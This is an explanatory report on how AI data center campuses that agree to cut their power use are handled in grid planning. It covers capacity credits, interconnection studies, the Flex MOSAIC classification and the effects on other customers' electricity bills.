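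A deliberate cut can also be too abrupt. Cutting 300 MW over 15 minutes, the ramp time in Phoenix, means shedding 20 MW a minute. Pausing a 300 MW training run all at once would shed all 300 MW within seconds. That might help a grid operator that has just lost a power plant, but at other times it could create the imbalance that operators are trying to avoid.

After a fault, a campus has to restore its load promptly but at a controlled rate. Henry (2026) notes in *Large Load Risk* that a load that returns too fast can cause further problems. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) warns that a load that stays low after a fault can lead to overloads and more outages.

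US rules on this are still being written. In May 2026, NERC issued a nonbinding industry alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), urging planners to collect each site's fastest expected ramp rates, its UPS settings and any plans to use on-site generation for demand response. In July, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year. The version that passed NERC's final ballot would apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026).

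Those first standards won't set minimum requirements for ride-through, a site's ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance, but NERC expects to add them in 2027. PJM (2026) asked FERC in November to approve its ride-through rules, effective 16 January 2027, with at least a year for existing sites to comply. PJM has not yet developed limits on ramp rates, which matter more for planned cuts. California's grid operator, CAISO, included such limits in a June draft, *Large Load Technical Requirements* (2026).

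## How planners decide what a promised cut is worth

Planners usually model a new data center campus at its full demand. OpenAI is essentially asking them to model the demand they would still have to serve after the campus cuts back. To do that, they have to decide how much of the promised cut to count.

### From full demand to dependable demand

In simplified form, the capacity a region must add for a new campus is

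added capacity need = (L − aF) × (1 + r)

where L is the campus's demand at the peak, F is the part it promises to cut, a is the capacity credit for that promise, and r is the reserve margin. Take a 1,000 MW campus that offers to cut 300 MW, in a region with a 15 percent margin. If planners ignore the offer, a is zero and the region needs another 1,150 MW. If they give it 80 percent credit, the need falls to

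(1,000 − 0.8 × 300) × 1.15 = 874 MW.

The 276 MW difference is about the size of a mid-sized gas plant. Even with full credit, the region would still need 805 MW.

L and F must be measured from the same starting point. If the utility expects the campus to draw only 800 MW at the peak, and the contract lets it stay at 700 MW in an emergency, the real cut is 100 MW. A planner who subtracts 240 MW from 800 MW would prepare for 560 MW of demand when it could be 700 MW.

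PJM does the calculation from the supply side. It keeps the campus in the forecast at full demand and counts the cut as capacity, crediting it, like power plants, at less than its nominal size. In its planning study for the year starting June 2027, PJM (2025) set a reserve margin of 20 percent and gave the average resource 77 percent credit. Multiplying 1.20 by 0.77, before rounding, gives 0.926 megawatts of credited capacity for each megawatt of peak demand, so a 1,000 MW campus needs 926 MW. At that year's 92 percent credit for demand response, a 300 MW cut supplies 276 MW of it (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence), and other resources must supply the remaining 650 MW. Georgia Power has no capacity market like PJM's, so any credit there has to come from the utility's own resource planning.

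### How simulations produce the credit

The usual method for estimating a is effective load carrying capability, or ELCC. It compares a real resource with an imaginary plant that never fails. PJM's version works roughly like this:

1. PJM simulates many possible years, hour by hour. According to Graf, in *Resource Adequacy Risk Modeling and Capacity Accreditation in PJM*, it uses weather patterns since June 1993 to construct demand, and records since 2012 to estimate how power plants perform at different temperatures.
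2. It raises or lowers demand until the simulated region runs short on an average of one day in ten years, the standard PJM plans to.
3. It adds a little perfect capacity and measures the fall in unserved energy, the megawatt-hours that customers wanted but the region could not supply.
4. It repeats the test with the same amount of the real resource.

The credit is then

a = fall in unserved energy from the resource ÷ fall from the same megawatts of perfect capacity.

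If 100 MW of perfect capacity prevents 500 MWh of shortages and 100 MW of demand response prevents 400 MWh, planners credit the demand response with 80 percent of its capacity.

A campus's record over the whole year therefore matters very little. It could respond flawlessly to fifty summer calls and still earn almost no credit if the simulated shortages all come on January nights when it can't respond. PJM's tool also leaves out transmission limits inside the region, so the credit doesn't reflect whether a cut would relieve a particular crowded line.

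### Why the credit falls

The length of emergencies matters most for a campus that runs on batteries. Suppose the simulations produce ten equally severe shortages, eight lasting 4 hours and two lasting 12. A campus that can sustain its cut for 5 hours covers 42 of the 56 shortage hours, or 75 percent. If five shortages last 4 hours and five last 12, the same campus covers 45 of 80 hours, and its credit drops to 56 percent.

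Credit also falls as more flexible load joins the grid. For example, if supply falls short by 200, 600, 900, 500 and 100 MW in five successive hours, one campus can reduce the worst shortfall from 900 to 600 MW by cutting 300 MW for one hour. A second campus has to cut for three hours to reduce it to 300 MW, and a third has to cut by varying amounts in all five hours to eliminate it. A campus with a two-hour battery can do the first job but not the other two.

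PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings* projects credits through 2042. The table also includes two earlier years from the planning study. Values after 2029/30 are only indicative.

| Year starting June | Demand response | 4-hour storage | 10-hour storage | Gas combustion turbine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 69% | 50% | 72% | 60% |
| 2027 | 92% | 58% | 78% | 61% |
| 2028 | 91% | 59% | 78% | 67% |
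| 2029 | 90% | 57% | 76% | 59% |
| 2030 | 84% | 42% | 66% | 56% |
| 2036 | 75% | 22% | 50% | 64% |
| 2042 | 75% | 19% | 47% | 71% |

Batteries lose most of their credit because winter shortages tend to last many hours. Demand response loses less, and PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings for Period 2028/2029 through 2042/2043* (2026) gives two reasons for its decline. First, PJM expects more of the shortage risk to fall in winter, when it assumes that demand response customers can cut less than in summer. Second, it expects batteries to make up more of the region's supply, and in a cold spell of several days they may run out of charge on the first day and have no chance to recharge. Perfect capacity running at 3 a.m. could recharge them for the second day and earns credit for doing so, but PJM doesn't assume that operators would call on demand response for that purpose.

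A single rating for all demand response will undervalue some compute campuses and overvalue others. The 91 percent figure is an average for a class made up largely of ordinary businesses, whose combined winter load falls at night to 63 percent of its morning level (Bruno 2025, *DR Availability Window*). A campus that draws roughly the same power around the clock can cut as much at 3 a.m. as at 9 a.m., so it might deserve a higher rating. But if it relies on a four-hour battery, it will perform more like the 59 percent class in a long emergency.

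PJM may also change the model itself. E3's *PJM ELCC / RRS Model Evaluation* (2025), an independent review that PJM commissioned, suggests that PJM study better ways to capture multi-day events and to dispatch demand response and storage.

### What the December 2022 storm revealed

On 23 and 24 December 2022, extreme cold knocked out about 47,000 MW of PJM's generation, nearly a quarter of its fleet. PJM called on demand response both days and got far less relief than its operators expected. Many of the customers had already slowed down or closed for the Christmas weekend, so they had little left to cut. A data center campus running at full power over the holiday would have had much more to cut.

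The second day's emergency lasted from 4:25 a.m. to 10 p.m., but in winter PJM's rules required demand response customers to respond only between 6 a.m. and 9 p.m.

PJM's planning at the time did not capture these problems well. Its *Demand Response Availability Window Problem / Opportunity Statement* (2024) acknowledges "substantial previously unrecognized reliability risk" in winter. PJM had also just started applying ELCC ratings to demand response. Together, these changes disadvantaged demand response because the model assumed it would contribute nothing outside its required hours. Bruno reports that about 17 percent of the simulated shortage hours were winter hours outside the required ones.

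PJM has since extended the obligation to all hours, starting in June 2027, and the credit for demand response rose from 69 to 92 percent. Roughly the same amount of demand response took part in the next auction, but the capacity PJM bought from it rose from 5,531 to 7,299 MW (PJM, 2025). Some of that gain is real, because customers must also respond at night. But the region's capacity requirement, measured in the same credited megawatts, also rose, and PJM estimates that the rule change improved the region's capacity balance by only about 705 MW.

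The reforms also addressed an error in F. PJM had measured each customer's winter demand at that customer's busiest hour and added the results. In Bruno's example, three customers peak at 600, 1,000 and 1,000 kW at different times. The old method gives 2,600 kW, although the three together never draw more than 2,000 kW. PJM proposed measuring all customers in the same morning hour.

In one of Bruno's test runs, the reforms raised the credit from 74 to 92 percent but reduced the demand response on offer from 7,954 to 5,705 MW. Multiplying the credit by the amount on offer shows that dependable cuts fell from 5,886 to 5,249 MW. Dependable capacity can therefore fall even when the credit rises, although in the actual auction the amount on offer did not drop like this.

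PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2025), objects to how PJM checks whether customers made their promised cuts. PJM compares a customer's use during an emergency with a fixed reference level based on past peaks, and ignores any increase above that level. If one campus uses 50 MW more than its reference level while another uses 50 MW less, PJM records a 50 MW cut even though there is no net reduction.

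### How much flexible load the grid could take

In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) estimated how much flexible load the existing US power system could take. Their Duke University study covers 22 balancing authorities, the organizations that match supply and demand in each area. Together, these serve about 95 percent of the country's peak demand.

For each area, they took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 and found the highest summer and winter peaks. They treated those records as the most the system could serve in each season. Then they added a constant new load to every hour and counted any excess over the record as energy the new load would have to give up. In symbols,

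curtailment rate = sum over the year of max(0, D + L − P) ÷ (8,760 × L)

where D is existing demand in an hour, L is the new load and P is the record for that season. They solved for the L that gave a chosen average rate over the nine years:

| Curtailment rate | New load nationwide | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
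| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The curtailment rate is the share of a new load's annual energy use that is cut, not the share of hours with cuts. At 0.25 percent, the cuts add up to the equivalent of 22 hours a year at full power, spread over 85 hours, so the average cut is about a quarter of the load's demand. PJM has room for the most new load, almost 18 GW at a 0.5 percent rate. Southern Company, Georgia Power's parent, has room for almost 8 GW at the same rate.

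The averages don't show how deep the worst cuts are. In the hour that set the record, existing demand already equals P, so the study's rule requires the new load to drop to zero. Cuts of 25 to 40 percent, like those in the Phoenix and London tests, wouldn't be enough unless batteries or generators covered the rest or the region used its reserves. The 76 GW estimate is therefore for load that can occasionally stop drawing from the grid completely, a much deeper cut than most data centers have offered.

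Norris and colleagues describe the result as a first-order estimate and warn against reading it as the load that could actually connect. They left out transmission limits and the time power plants need to start up and change output. They also used peak demand as a stand-in for the risk of shortages, which works less well as wind and solar grow because shortages can then occur when demand is below its peak.

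The study also misses emergencies that begin with failing power plants, as in December 2022, because it counts only demand. It treats a cold day with a quarter of the plants out of service the same as any other day with equal demand. Norris and colleagues also assume that a system able to meet its summer peak could serve the same demand in April or October, when owners take many plants offline for maintenance. PJM expects autumn to account for a growing share of its shortage risk from the mid-2030s, partly because of that maintenance.

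Norris and colleagues argue that their estimate of how much new load the grid can take may be too low. Utilities keep reserves above the highest demand they have seen, and real loads aren't constant, so some would need to give up less energy than the model assumes. The point about reserves is weaker in PJM than it was in early 2025. PJM (2026) announced in July that its capacity auction for the year starting June 2028 had fallen 6,831 MW short of the reliability requirement. Norris and colleagues' estimate could still hold, since a campus that really can drop to zero adds little to the requirement. But the region has less spare capacity to cover any campus that fails to cut, and as other demand grows, operators would need to call for cuts more often than the 2016–2024 data suggest.

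*Powering Data Centers in a High Growth Era* (Ratnayake, 2026), from the research institute EPRI, gives a newer figure of more than 100 GW for the potential. That is in line with Duke's results for rates between 0.5 and 1 percent, but the slides don't show how the figure was derived, so it's hard to treat it as independent confirmation. Local estimates will be more useful than another national total, and EPRI has also introduced a framework that planners can use to estimate the room in their own systems. It accounts for location, timing and the kind of flexibility each data center offers.

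### What makes a promise dependable

A demand response customer can usually ignore a call to cut its load and accept the consequences. Utility Dive (2026) reported what would make two utilities trust a data center more. Chris Karwick of Silicon Valley Power, a city-owned utility in California, wants full control of the breaker that connects the campus, which he called "non-negotiable" for a data center that wants faster connection and extra capacity. Isaac Barrow of Portland General Electric wants guarantees that the utility can see the campus's load and dispatch its cuts.

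Emerald AI offers a less strict arrangement. The utility requests a cut through the company's software, within limits agreed in advance on the cut's size, notice, frequency and length, and the software selects which jobs to slow. The data center also sets "hard floors", minimum power levels that protect critical work. Planners can count only the power above those floors, because the software does not reduce power below them, even in an emergency.

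With a breaker, the utility can force the cut even if the operator refuses. But opening the breaker on a gigawatt campus disconnects the whole load at once, which could cause the kind of sudden imbalance that Northern Virginia has experienced several times since 2024. Ratnayake told Utility Dive that data centers find breakers hard to accept because they lose control and the cut could damage sensitive hardware. A breaker probably works best as a backup, with software making the ordinary cuts.

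Telemetry makes either arrangement safer. If an operator can see within a minute that a campus hasn't responded, the operator may still have time to call on another resource.

Tests can show that the equipment works, but they show less about whether a company will give up valuable computing when the grid needs it. Before the London trial, the partners took the cluster out of production, according to EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)*, so no paying customer's work was at stake. EPRI and its partners plan a larger test in late 2026 at the Aurora site in Manassas, Virginia, with nearly 100 MW of flexible AI load. A good test for planning would come without warning, in the season when the region expects shortages, and last as long as the contract requires.

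Forfeiting the payment may not be a large enough penalty. Suppose a campus receives $100,000 a year for each megawatt it promises to cut, and the utility calls on it for 50 hours that year. If its computing is worth $5,000 per MWh, ignoring every call would preserve $250,000 of computing per megawatt. The campus would still be $150,000 per megawatt ahead after forfeiting the whole year's payment. Barrow similarly said that traditional bill credits are too small to guarantee that data centers will cut lucrative work.

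An earlier connection is worth far more to a developer than a bill credit, but the utility can't take it back once the campus is running. The contract needs a threat that lasts, such as a lower limit on the campus's power after a missed call. CSIS recommends binding data centers by contract to operate as they claim they will in their applications. (The CSIS paper's author advises Emerald AI.)

Outsiders often can't judge how strong these commitments are. Google announced in March 2026 that it had included 1 GW of demand response in its contracts with several US utilities. Rahkonen (2026) points out in *Grid flexibility classification gives structure to demand response* that Google has not disclosed how long the cuts last, how much each site has committed, or whether taking part is mandatory.

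### Flex MOSAIC

Utilities ask data centers what flexibility they can offer, and data centers reply that they first need to know what the utility wants. Irene Danti Lopez, who works on flexible data centers at EPRI, described this circular conversation in EPRI Journal's *How a Common Language for Flexibility Can Speed Large Load Interconnection* (2026). EPRI launched Flex MOSAIC, a voluntary classification, in March 2026 to address this problem. The figures below come from Ratnayake and Rahkonen, and the descriptions follow EPRI's *Large Load Classifications* (2026).

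| Class | Notice | Length of cut | Use in a year | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Critical Peaking | A day ahead | Up to 5 hours | About 1% of hours (88) | Rare, brief emergencies |
| B, Peaking | A day ahead | Up to 5 hours | About 5% (438) | More routine peaks |
| C, Prolonged | A day ahead | 24 hours or more | Up to 10% (876) | Long events, such as transmission outages |
| D, Fast | 5 minutes | Up to 2 hours | About 8% (701) | Sudden grid problems |
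| E, Fully Grid Responsive | 5 minutes | 24 hours or more | Over 30% (2,628) | Any grid condition |

Classes C and D each include everything in A and B, and E includes all the others. Some details are still unsettled. Rahkonen says participants have discussed anything from 8 hours to two days for the longest cuts.

Class A allows about as many hours as Duke's 0.25 percent case, which needs 85 hours of cuts a year, averaging under two hours each. The 0.5 percent case needs 177 hours, which would require Class B. Neither class could have covered the seventeen-and-a-half-hour emergency in December 2022. A Class C cut could have lasted long enough, but only if PJM had known a day ahead that it would need it. Only Class E allows cuts that long on short notice.

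The higher classes require different equipment. Rahkonen suggests that ordinary backup generators could meet Class A in some places. Class B typically needs cleaner diesel generators, which cost 25 to 50 percent more to buy and run, or gas engines or turbines with pollution controls. For Class E, he expects data centers to need a dedicated or shared power plant.

Planners need two numbers for their formula, the depth of the cut and its capacity credit, and a Flex MOSAIC class doesn't provide either. The classes specify speed, length and frequency, but so far not depth. Rahkonen reports that in EPRI's demonstration tool a data center can reach Class A with only 20 percent computational flexibility, so a planner can't tell from the label alone whether a 1,000 MW campus can cut 200 MW or its full load. The capacity credit also depends on the region. A five-hour cut is worth more where shortages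 come on summer evenings than where they come during long winter storms.

More than 50 organizations have signed EPRI's *An Open Letter to the Power and Digital Infrastructure Industries*, which supports the framework. They include NERC, the grid operators MISO and SPP, the utility company Exelon, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The letter describes the framework as non-binding and notes that EPRI does not set standards. EPRI planned to publish a final version of the framework by October 2026, with tools to help utilities and data centers apply it. EPRI's page *Inside Flex MOSAIC™* still lists the tool for working out a site's class as "coming soon".

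## How flexibility can shorten the wait for a connection

A capacity credit helps a campus in a region that is short of power plants. Many campuses are instead waiting for equipment, such as a line or transformer, that the utility's engineers decided was necessary. Flexibility can shorten that wait if it changes what the utility has to build or lets the campus run during construction.

### The one-element-out test

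In the system impact study, engineers first check that no line or transformer would exceed its limits at peak demand with the campus connected. They then repeat the check with each important element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator, removed one at a time. Engineers call this the N-1 test because the grid has to keep working with any one of its N parts missing. Otherwise, a single failure could overload another line, causing it to switch off and push its power onto others.

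Suppose two lines, each able to carry 600 MW, feed an area where demand peaks at 400 MW. If one line fails, the other can carry everything. Then a 500 MW data center campus applies to connect, which would raise the peak to 900 MW. Each line would carry about 450 MW with both working, but if one failed, the other would have to carry all 900 MW, 50 percent over its limit. Because the grid must be able to meet peak demand with one line out, the campus has to wait for a third line, even though the existing two could serve it almost all the time.

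The campus can still have some firm service:

firm limit = capacity left after the worst single failure − existing peak demand = 600 − 400 = 200 MW.

The data center can use the other 300 MW only if it can cut its demand by that much within minutes of a line failure. NERC's planning standards generally don't let a utility plan to cut off firm customers after a single failure like this, but they are less restrictive about cutting off customers who have agreed to it.

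The time the campus has to cut its load depends on how far the surviving line can briefly exceed its normal limit. If the line can carry 900 MW for 15 minutes, the campus can shed 20 MW a minute. If it can carry only 750 MW for that long, the campus needs an automatic switch to drop 150 MW almost instantly, and then has to shed another 150 MW over the 15 minutes. The instant drop could conflict with rules on how fast large loads can change. SPP, the grid operator for much of the central US, limits them to ramps of 20 MW a minute, according to Climate Solutions Law.

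The cut also has to last until the line is back in service, which could take days. In EPRI's Flex MOSAIC scheme, only Class E combines five minutes' notice with cuts that long.

The campus could instead cut its demand before anything fails, whenever the forecast shows that losing a line would cause an overload. This is easier because it needs only a forecast and a schedule. But in this example, the campus would have to cut back whenever the rest of the area draws more than 100 MW, which is probably almost every hour of the year. If it waited until a line was out, it would cut back only during faults and planned maintenance.

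Reducing power use ahead of peaks works better for a smaller campus. A 250 MW campus would have to cut back only when the rest of the area draws more than 350 MW, which might be a few dozen hours a year.

### Ways to connect before the grid is ready

Utilities and developers have four main arrangements to choose from. For the 500 MW campus, they would work like this:

| Arrangement | Service at first | Service later |
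|---|---|---|
| Non-firm until upgrades finish | 200 MW firm, 300 MW curtailable | 500 MW firm once the third line opens |
| Permanent non-firm | 200 MW firm, 300 MW curtailable | The same, with no third line |
| Phased ramp | 200 MW firm | 500 MW firm once the third line opens |
| Bringing its own capacity | Depends on where the new capacity is | Depends on the contract |

The first arrangement lets the campus run the most computing early. Permanent non-firm service also avoids the cost of the third line, but the campus takes on more risk. If the area's other demand grows from 400 to 450 MW, the grid has room for only 150 MW of firm service, so the contract has to specify whether the campus accepts deeper cuts or the utility builds more capacity.

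A phased ramp requires no flexibility. It suits a developer who will take years to fill the buildings anyway, but not one who wants all 500 MW in year three if the line won't open until year six.

Under the last arrangement, the developer contracts for new power plants, batteries or virtual power plants (many small devices that a company operates together) instead of waiting for the utility to find the capacity. This helps if the region lacks generation, but it relieves the two crowded lines only if the new capacity is on the campus's side of them, as a 300 MW generator on site would be.

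### The study of six PJM sites

*Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public estimate of the time saved. The researchers work at the grid software company Camus, the modeling firm encoord and Princeton University's ZERO Lab. Google funded the study and reviewed it before publication, but the researchers say the conclusions are their own.

The study took six real candidate sites in one PJM utility's territory and added a hypothetical 500 MW campus to each, one at a time. It used the utility's transmission model and operating data to simulate every hour of a year and test the effects of equipment failures. Where a failure would have caused a violation, the study added a constraint and reran the simulation. This produced a list of the hours when the grid couldn't serve the whole campus. A second model then selected the cheapest mix of batteries,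 gas generators, solar panels and computing cuts to cover those hours.

Two sites, code-named Shark and Snake, had enough transmission for the full 500 MW. The other four did not:

| Site | Firm limit | Hours of cuts a year | Deepest cut | Longest cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 326 MW | 7 | 109 MW | 4 hours |
| Whale | 322 MW | 11 | 113 MW | 4 hours |
| Pony | 314 MW | 13 | 121 MW | 5 hours |
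| Hare | 154 MW | 35 | 281 MW | 16 hours |

Brancucci and colleagues add about 32 hours a year at every site for regional generation shortages, which brings the total at Hare to 67 hours. Even there, full grid power is available for more than 99 percent of the year.

Koala could cover its transmission cuts by reducing computing alone, but it would need the full 25 percent reduction that the researchers assume is possible. Besides reducing computing, Hare needs around 150 MW of four-hour batteries and 50 MW of gas generation.

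The headline result is that a flexible campus that brings its own capacity could reach full power in two years, three to five years sooner than usual. Those figures come from assumptions rather than from the models. Brancucci and colleagues assume that the campus and its basic connection take two years to build, that major transmission upgrades take five to seven, and that new generation takes about five. Subtracting two from five and seven gives the time saved. The models test whether the campus could run at full power during the wait, and at what cost.

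The depth of the cuts also depends on the assumption that the campus never draws more than about 435 MW of its 500 MW connection. The deepest cut at each site is 435 MW minus the firm limit. A campus that used its whole connection would need cuts about 65 MW deeper, and probably more of them. Brancucci and colleagues consider their load profile conservative because most data centers use less of their connections than the modeled campus does.

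Bringing enough capacity may be the hardest part. The researchers estimate that a campus could contract for 158 MW of credited off-site capacity within two years, with a range of 79 to 474 MW in alternative cases. Solar would provide 118 MW of the 158 MW, but PJM credits solar at only about 6 percent of its rated capacity, so the campus would need contracts for some 2,000 MW of panels. Koala would also need 202 MW of gas generators on site.

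The result also depends on how many campuses connect. When the researchers added all six at once, at 700 MW each, the worst site needed 166 hours of transmission cuts a year, and the energy it had to replace rose from 2,299 to 24,628 MWh. These campuses were also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding more of them. The researchers attribute the increase to congestion on a few lines and say it shows the need for continued upgrades.

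Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research raised the related problem that modeling flexibility site by site leaves out effects elsewhere on the grid, according to Latitude Media's *A Google-backed blueprint for FERC's data center fast lane*. Taking a large load or generator offline can redirect power across PJM and require upgrades far from the campus.

Some of the wait may be avoidable without flexibility. All six sites are within about 125 miles of each other, so a developer who knew where the spare capacity was could have chosen Shark or Snake. The Salata Institute's *Making room for data centers without derailing the energy transition* (2026) describes a *Nature Communications* paper that also looks at smarter siting, combined with flexible power use. Line limits can also vary with the weather, because wind and cold allow a line to carry more power. When Brancucci and colleagues modeled this,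 neither Koala nor Hare needed any transmission cuts at 500 MW, though they describe the modeling as simple and in need of detailed follow-up.

Still, the study helps explain why developers might accept the terms. Connecting three years early would add $2.3 billion to $3.2 billion in earnings per site, while the equipment and capacity contracts would cost $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion. The investment starts to pay off if it saves about two years. These figures assume annual revenue of $8 million per megawatt and a 45 percent margin before interest, taxes and depreciation.

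### Projects under way

Portland General Electric (PGE) has put a version of this into practice in Hillsboro, Oregon, a hub for data centers and chipmaking. St. John reported in *Oregon utility tries out a faster, cheaper way to power data centers* that demand there was already pushing the local transmission network close to its limits, but only for a few hours on perhaps five to ten days a year. PGE worked with GridCARE, a startup whose software simulates hundreds of thousands of combinations of demand, equipment failures and flexible resources. They found room for about 80 MW of new data center load in 2026.

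PGE's Larry Bekkedahl told St. John that customers willing to be flexible go to the top of the queue, while those who want full power at all times wait for new transmission. The 80 MW is part of more than 400 MW that Portland General Electric and GridCARE (2025) expected to energize by 2029, so most of the growth would come later.

A 72 MW site in Hillsboro, owned by Aligned Data Centers, is the closest public case to a campus already energized this way. The building was finished but faced a wait for power that could have lasted years, according to Matt Barnes of Calibrant Energy, which is supplying a battery for the site. In Energy-Storage.news' *Turning data centres from a 'potential liability to a grid asset'*, Barnes said the site received its first power in 2025 and needs the battery to reach full power. The battery can deliver 31 MW for two hours, and PGE will decide when to use it.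 At full output, it would reduce the site's net grid demand from 72 to 41 MW without slowing any computers.

The first power arrived before the battery was built, so it isn't evidence that the battery sped up the connection. The test is how soon the site reaches full power. Macquarie, an investor in the project, expected the battery to start operating in the second half of 2026. In *Data Center Advisory Committee*, a presentation to Oregon's data center committee on 29 May, McFarland (2026) described the 80 MW as capacity that PGE had uncovered, but gave no figure for how much of it data centers were using. PGE is also getting more capacity from its wires through sensors on 13 transmission lines and nearly 30 projects to install conductors that carry more current.

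National Grid announced a similar partnership with GridCARE in New York in March 2026. The companies said the software could cut the time to connect from several years to "as little as six to 12 months", Utility Dive reported. The announcement named no customers, so this is an estimate from companies with an interest in the product. It is also much more ambitious than the two years that Brancucci and colleagues assume.

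### What still takes time

Flexibility doesn't speed up equipment delivery. Even a fully flexible campus needs its own substation, and in recent years large transformers and high-voltage breakers have often taken two to four years to arrive. If the basic connection takes three years instead of the two that Brancucci and colleagues assume, the time saved falls to between two and four years. If it saved only two years, the investment would barely pay off.

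The developer also has to finish the buildings and get permits, including air permits for any generators it adds to become flexible. In Texas, even projects with approval to energize are often not running yet. An ERCOT slide in conference presentations published by NERC (2026) listed 5,728 MW of large loads operating in February and another 3,058 MW that had approval but weren't operating, so about a third of the approved load still needed something other than ERCOT's permission.

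Flexibility can also fail to match the problem, because a regional shortage and a failed line can require cuts at different hours. Brancucci and colleagues want regulators to treat cuts for the two purposes as separate commitments. A campus could make both commitments, but it would need enough batteries or generators for days when both apply. The researchers couldn't estimate how often such days would occur, because their regional model works by season instead of by hour.

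SPP's new temporary service for large loads that agree to curtailment can last up to seven years while the customer waits for firm service, Utility Dive reported. If an operator writes off its chips over five years, the first set could run on non-firm power for its whole working life. Grid upgrades can also be delayed, and a utility may feel less pressure to finish a line once the campus is running without it. Bekkedahl called flexibility "just a bridging strategy" and said PGE would still have to build more transmission and generation. More campuses may soon face this choice, since FERC told grid operators in June 2026 to address new transmission services for flexible loads, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*.

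### Putting flexibility into the study

Most of these arrangements work around the result of the interconnection study, but CSIS proposes changing the study's inputs. Developers would bring a verifiable operating profile to the first study meeting, showing how the data center campus will operate at peak times and in emergencies. Engineers would use that profile in their simulations instead of assuming full demand. In return for a binding plan to cut its power use, the campus would get a faster or larger connection.

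Under its profile, the 500 MW campus might have to cut its demand to 200 MW within 15 minutes of a signal, stay there until the failed line is back in service, and then raise demand by no more than 20 MW a minute. The engineers could then model the line failure with the campus at 200 MW, as long as the surviving line can carry the extra load for those 15 minutes.

CSIS also objects to how studies treat equipment on the same site. Engineers may add up the worst-case demand of each piece, so they could count the 500 MW campus and a 300 MW battery next to it as 800 MW of demand. This assumes the operator would charge the battery at the worst possible time. A binding commitment not to charge at such times would remove the need for that assumption.

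A profile is useful only while it is accurate, and a developer may replace its chips or power equipment after the study. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) recommends clear policies for significant changes made after a study, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026). These policies could require fixes before the campus is energized, or restrict how it operates until the fixes are in place.

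Some utilities are already starting to do this. As part of its study process, PGE identifies what flexibility each new data center can offer, according to Utility Dive. But utilities are wary of depending on that flexibility. Ratnayake said they have learned from demand response that they can't always count on voluntary cuts. Bekkedahl said of PGE's project, "We want to see it in action before we believe it."

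Developers may give up some control over their computing if the alternative is a long wait. Steven Carlini of Schneider Electric, which supplies equipment to data centers, doubts that they want to slow their computing, but thinks they would rather have 80 percent of a data center working than none of it.

Liability may be harder to settle. If the campus fails to cut its power use when asked and the remaining line switches off, other customers with 400 MW of demand lose power, and the utility has to explain to them why it relied on the campus's promise. If the utility opens the campus's breaker to prevent that, it risks damaging hardware that Ratnayake says is probably worth much more than many power system assets. An interconnection agreement can specify in advance who bears each loss. But a utility that doubts it could recover the cost of a blackout from the campus has good reason to make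 the campus wait for the third line.

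## What flexible campuses do to other customers' bills

A campus's flexibility can save money by letting a utility build less, but the savings don't always reach other customers. According to Geman, OpenAI argues that a campus's steady demand spreads the grid's fixed costs over more sales, while its flexibility curbs demand at busy times. Whether other customers' bills fall depends on what it costs to serve the campus and how much of that cost the campus pays.

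### Fixed costs and the average rate

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1,000 million a year and sells 20 million MWh. That works out to $50 per MWh, before fuel. A 1,000 MW campus then connects and runs at 80 percent of full power on average, adding about 7 million MWh a year. If the utility needs another $400 million a year of plants and lines to serve it, the average becomes

($1,000 million + $400 million) ÷ 27 million MWh = $51.85 per MWh.

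If flexibility reduces the new fixed costs to $300 million, the average falls to $48.15. A household that uses 1,000 kWh a month would pay $1.85 a month more in the first case and $1.85 less in the second. The break-even point is

current average × added sales = $50 × 7 million MWh = $350 million.

Steady demand therefore lowers the average when the campus costs less per MWh to serve than the utility's existing customers do. This is likely if the utility has idle plants and lines, but less likely if it has to build new ones, because today's average includes old equipment that customers have mostly paid off.

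The result also depends on how much electricity the campus uses. Most data centers run at about 80 percent of capacity, according to the MIT News article *How data centers can better manage energy use* (Dizikes, 2026). But Smith and colleagues assume average use is half the size of the grid connection. If the utility builds for 1,000 MW and the campus averages 500 MW, the break-even point drops to $219 million. The average rate would then rise above $53, even if flexibility held new costs to $300 million.

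In the earlier planning example, a 300 MW cut with an 80 percent capacity credit reduced the capacity a region needed by 276 MW. If new capacity costs $250,000 per megawatt a year, that saves $69 million, which would bring the average down to $49.30. For the saving to reach $100 million, the other $31 million would have to come from lines or substations that the utility no longer needs. If planners give the promise no credit, or the utility has already built the plant, a cut saves some fuel but no fixed costs.

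OpenAI's two arguments are compatible because emergency cuts barely reduce electricity sales. Cutting demand by 300 MW for 50 hours reduces this campus's annual electricity purchases by about 0.2 percent.

### Who keeps the saving

So far, the example has assumed that the campus pays the same average rate as everyone else. Large customers usually pay a different rate, and the choice of rate can matter more to other customers than the flexibility does:

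| Case | Campus pays per year | Others pay per year | Others' rate per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campus | – | $1,000 million | $50.00 |
| Firm campus at the average rate | $363 million | $1,037 million | $51.85 |
| Flexible campus at the average rate | $337 million | $963 million | $48.15 |
| Firm campus that pays its added costs | $400 million | $1,000 million | $50.00 |
| Flexible campus that pays its added costs | $300 million | $1,000 million | $50.00 |
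| Flexible campus at the average rate, less a $50 million discount | $287 million | $1,013 million | $50.65 |

If the campus pays exactly the costs it adds, other customers pay $50 per MWh whether or not it is flexible, and the campus keeps the whole $100 million saving. Their bills fall only if the campus also contributes to the costs that existed before it arrived. An extra $5 per MWh from the campus, or $35 million a year, would lower everyone else's rate to $48.25.

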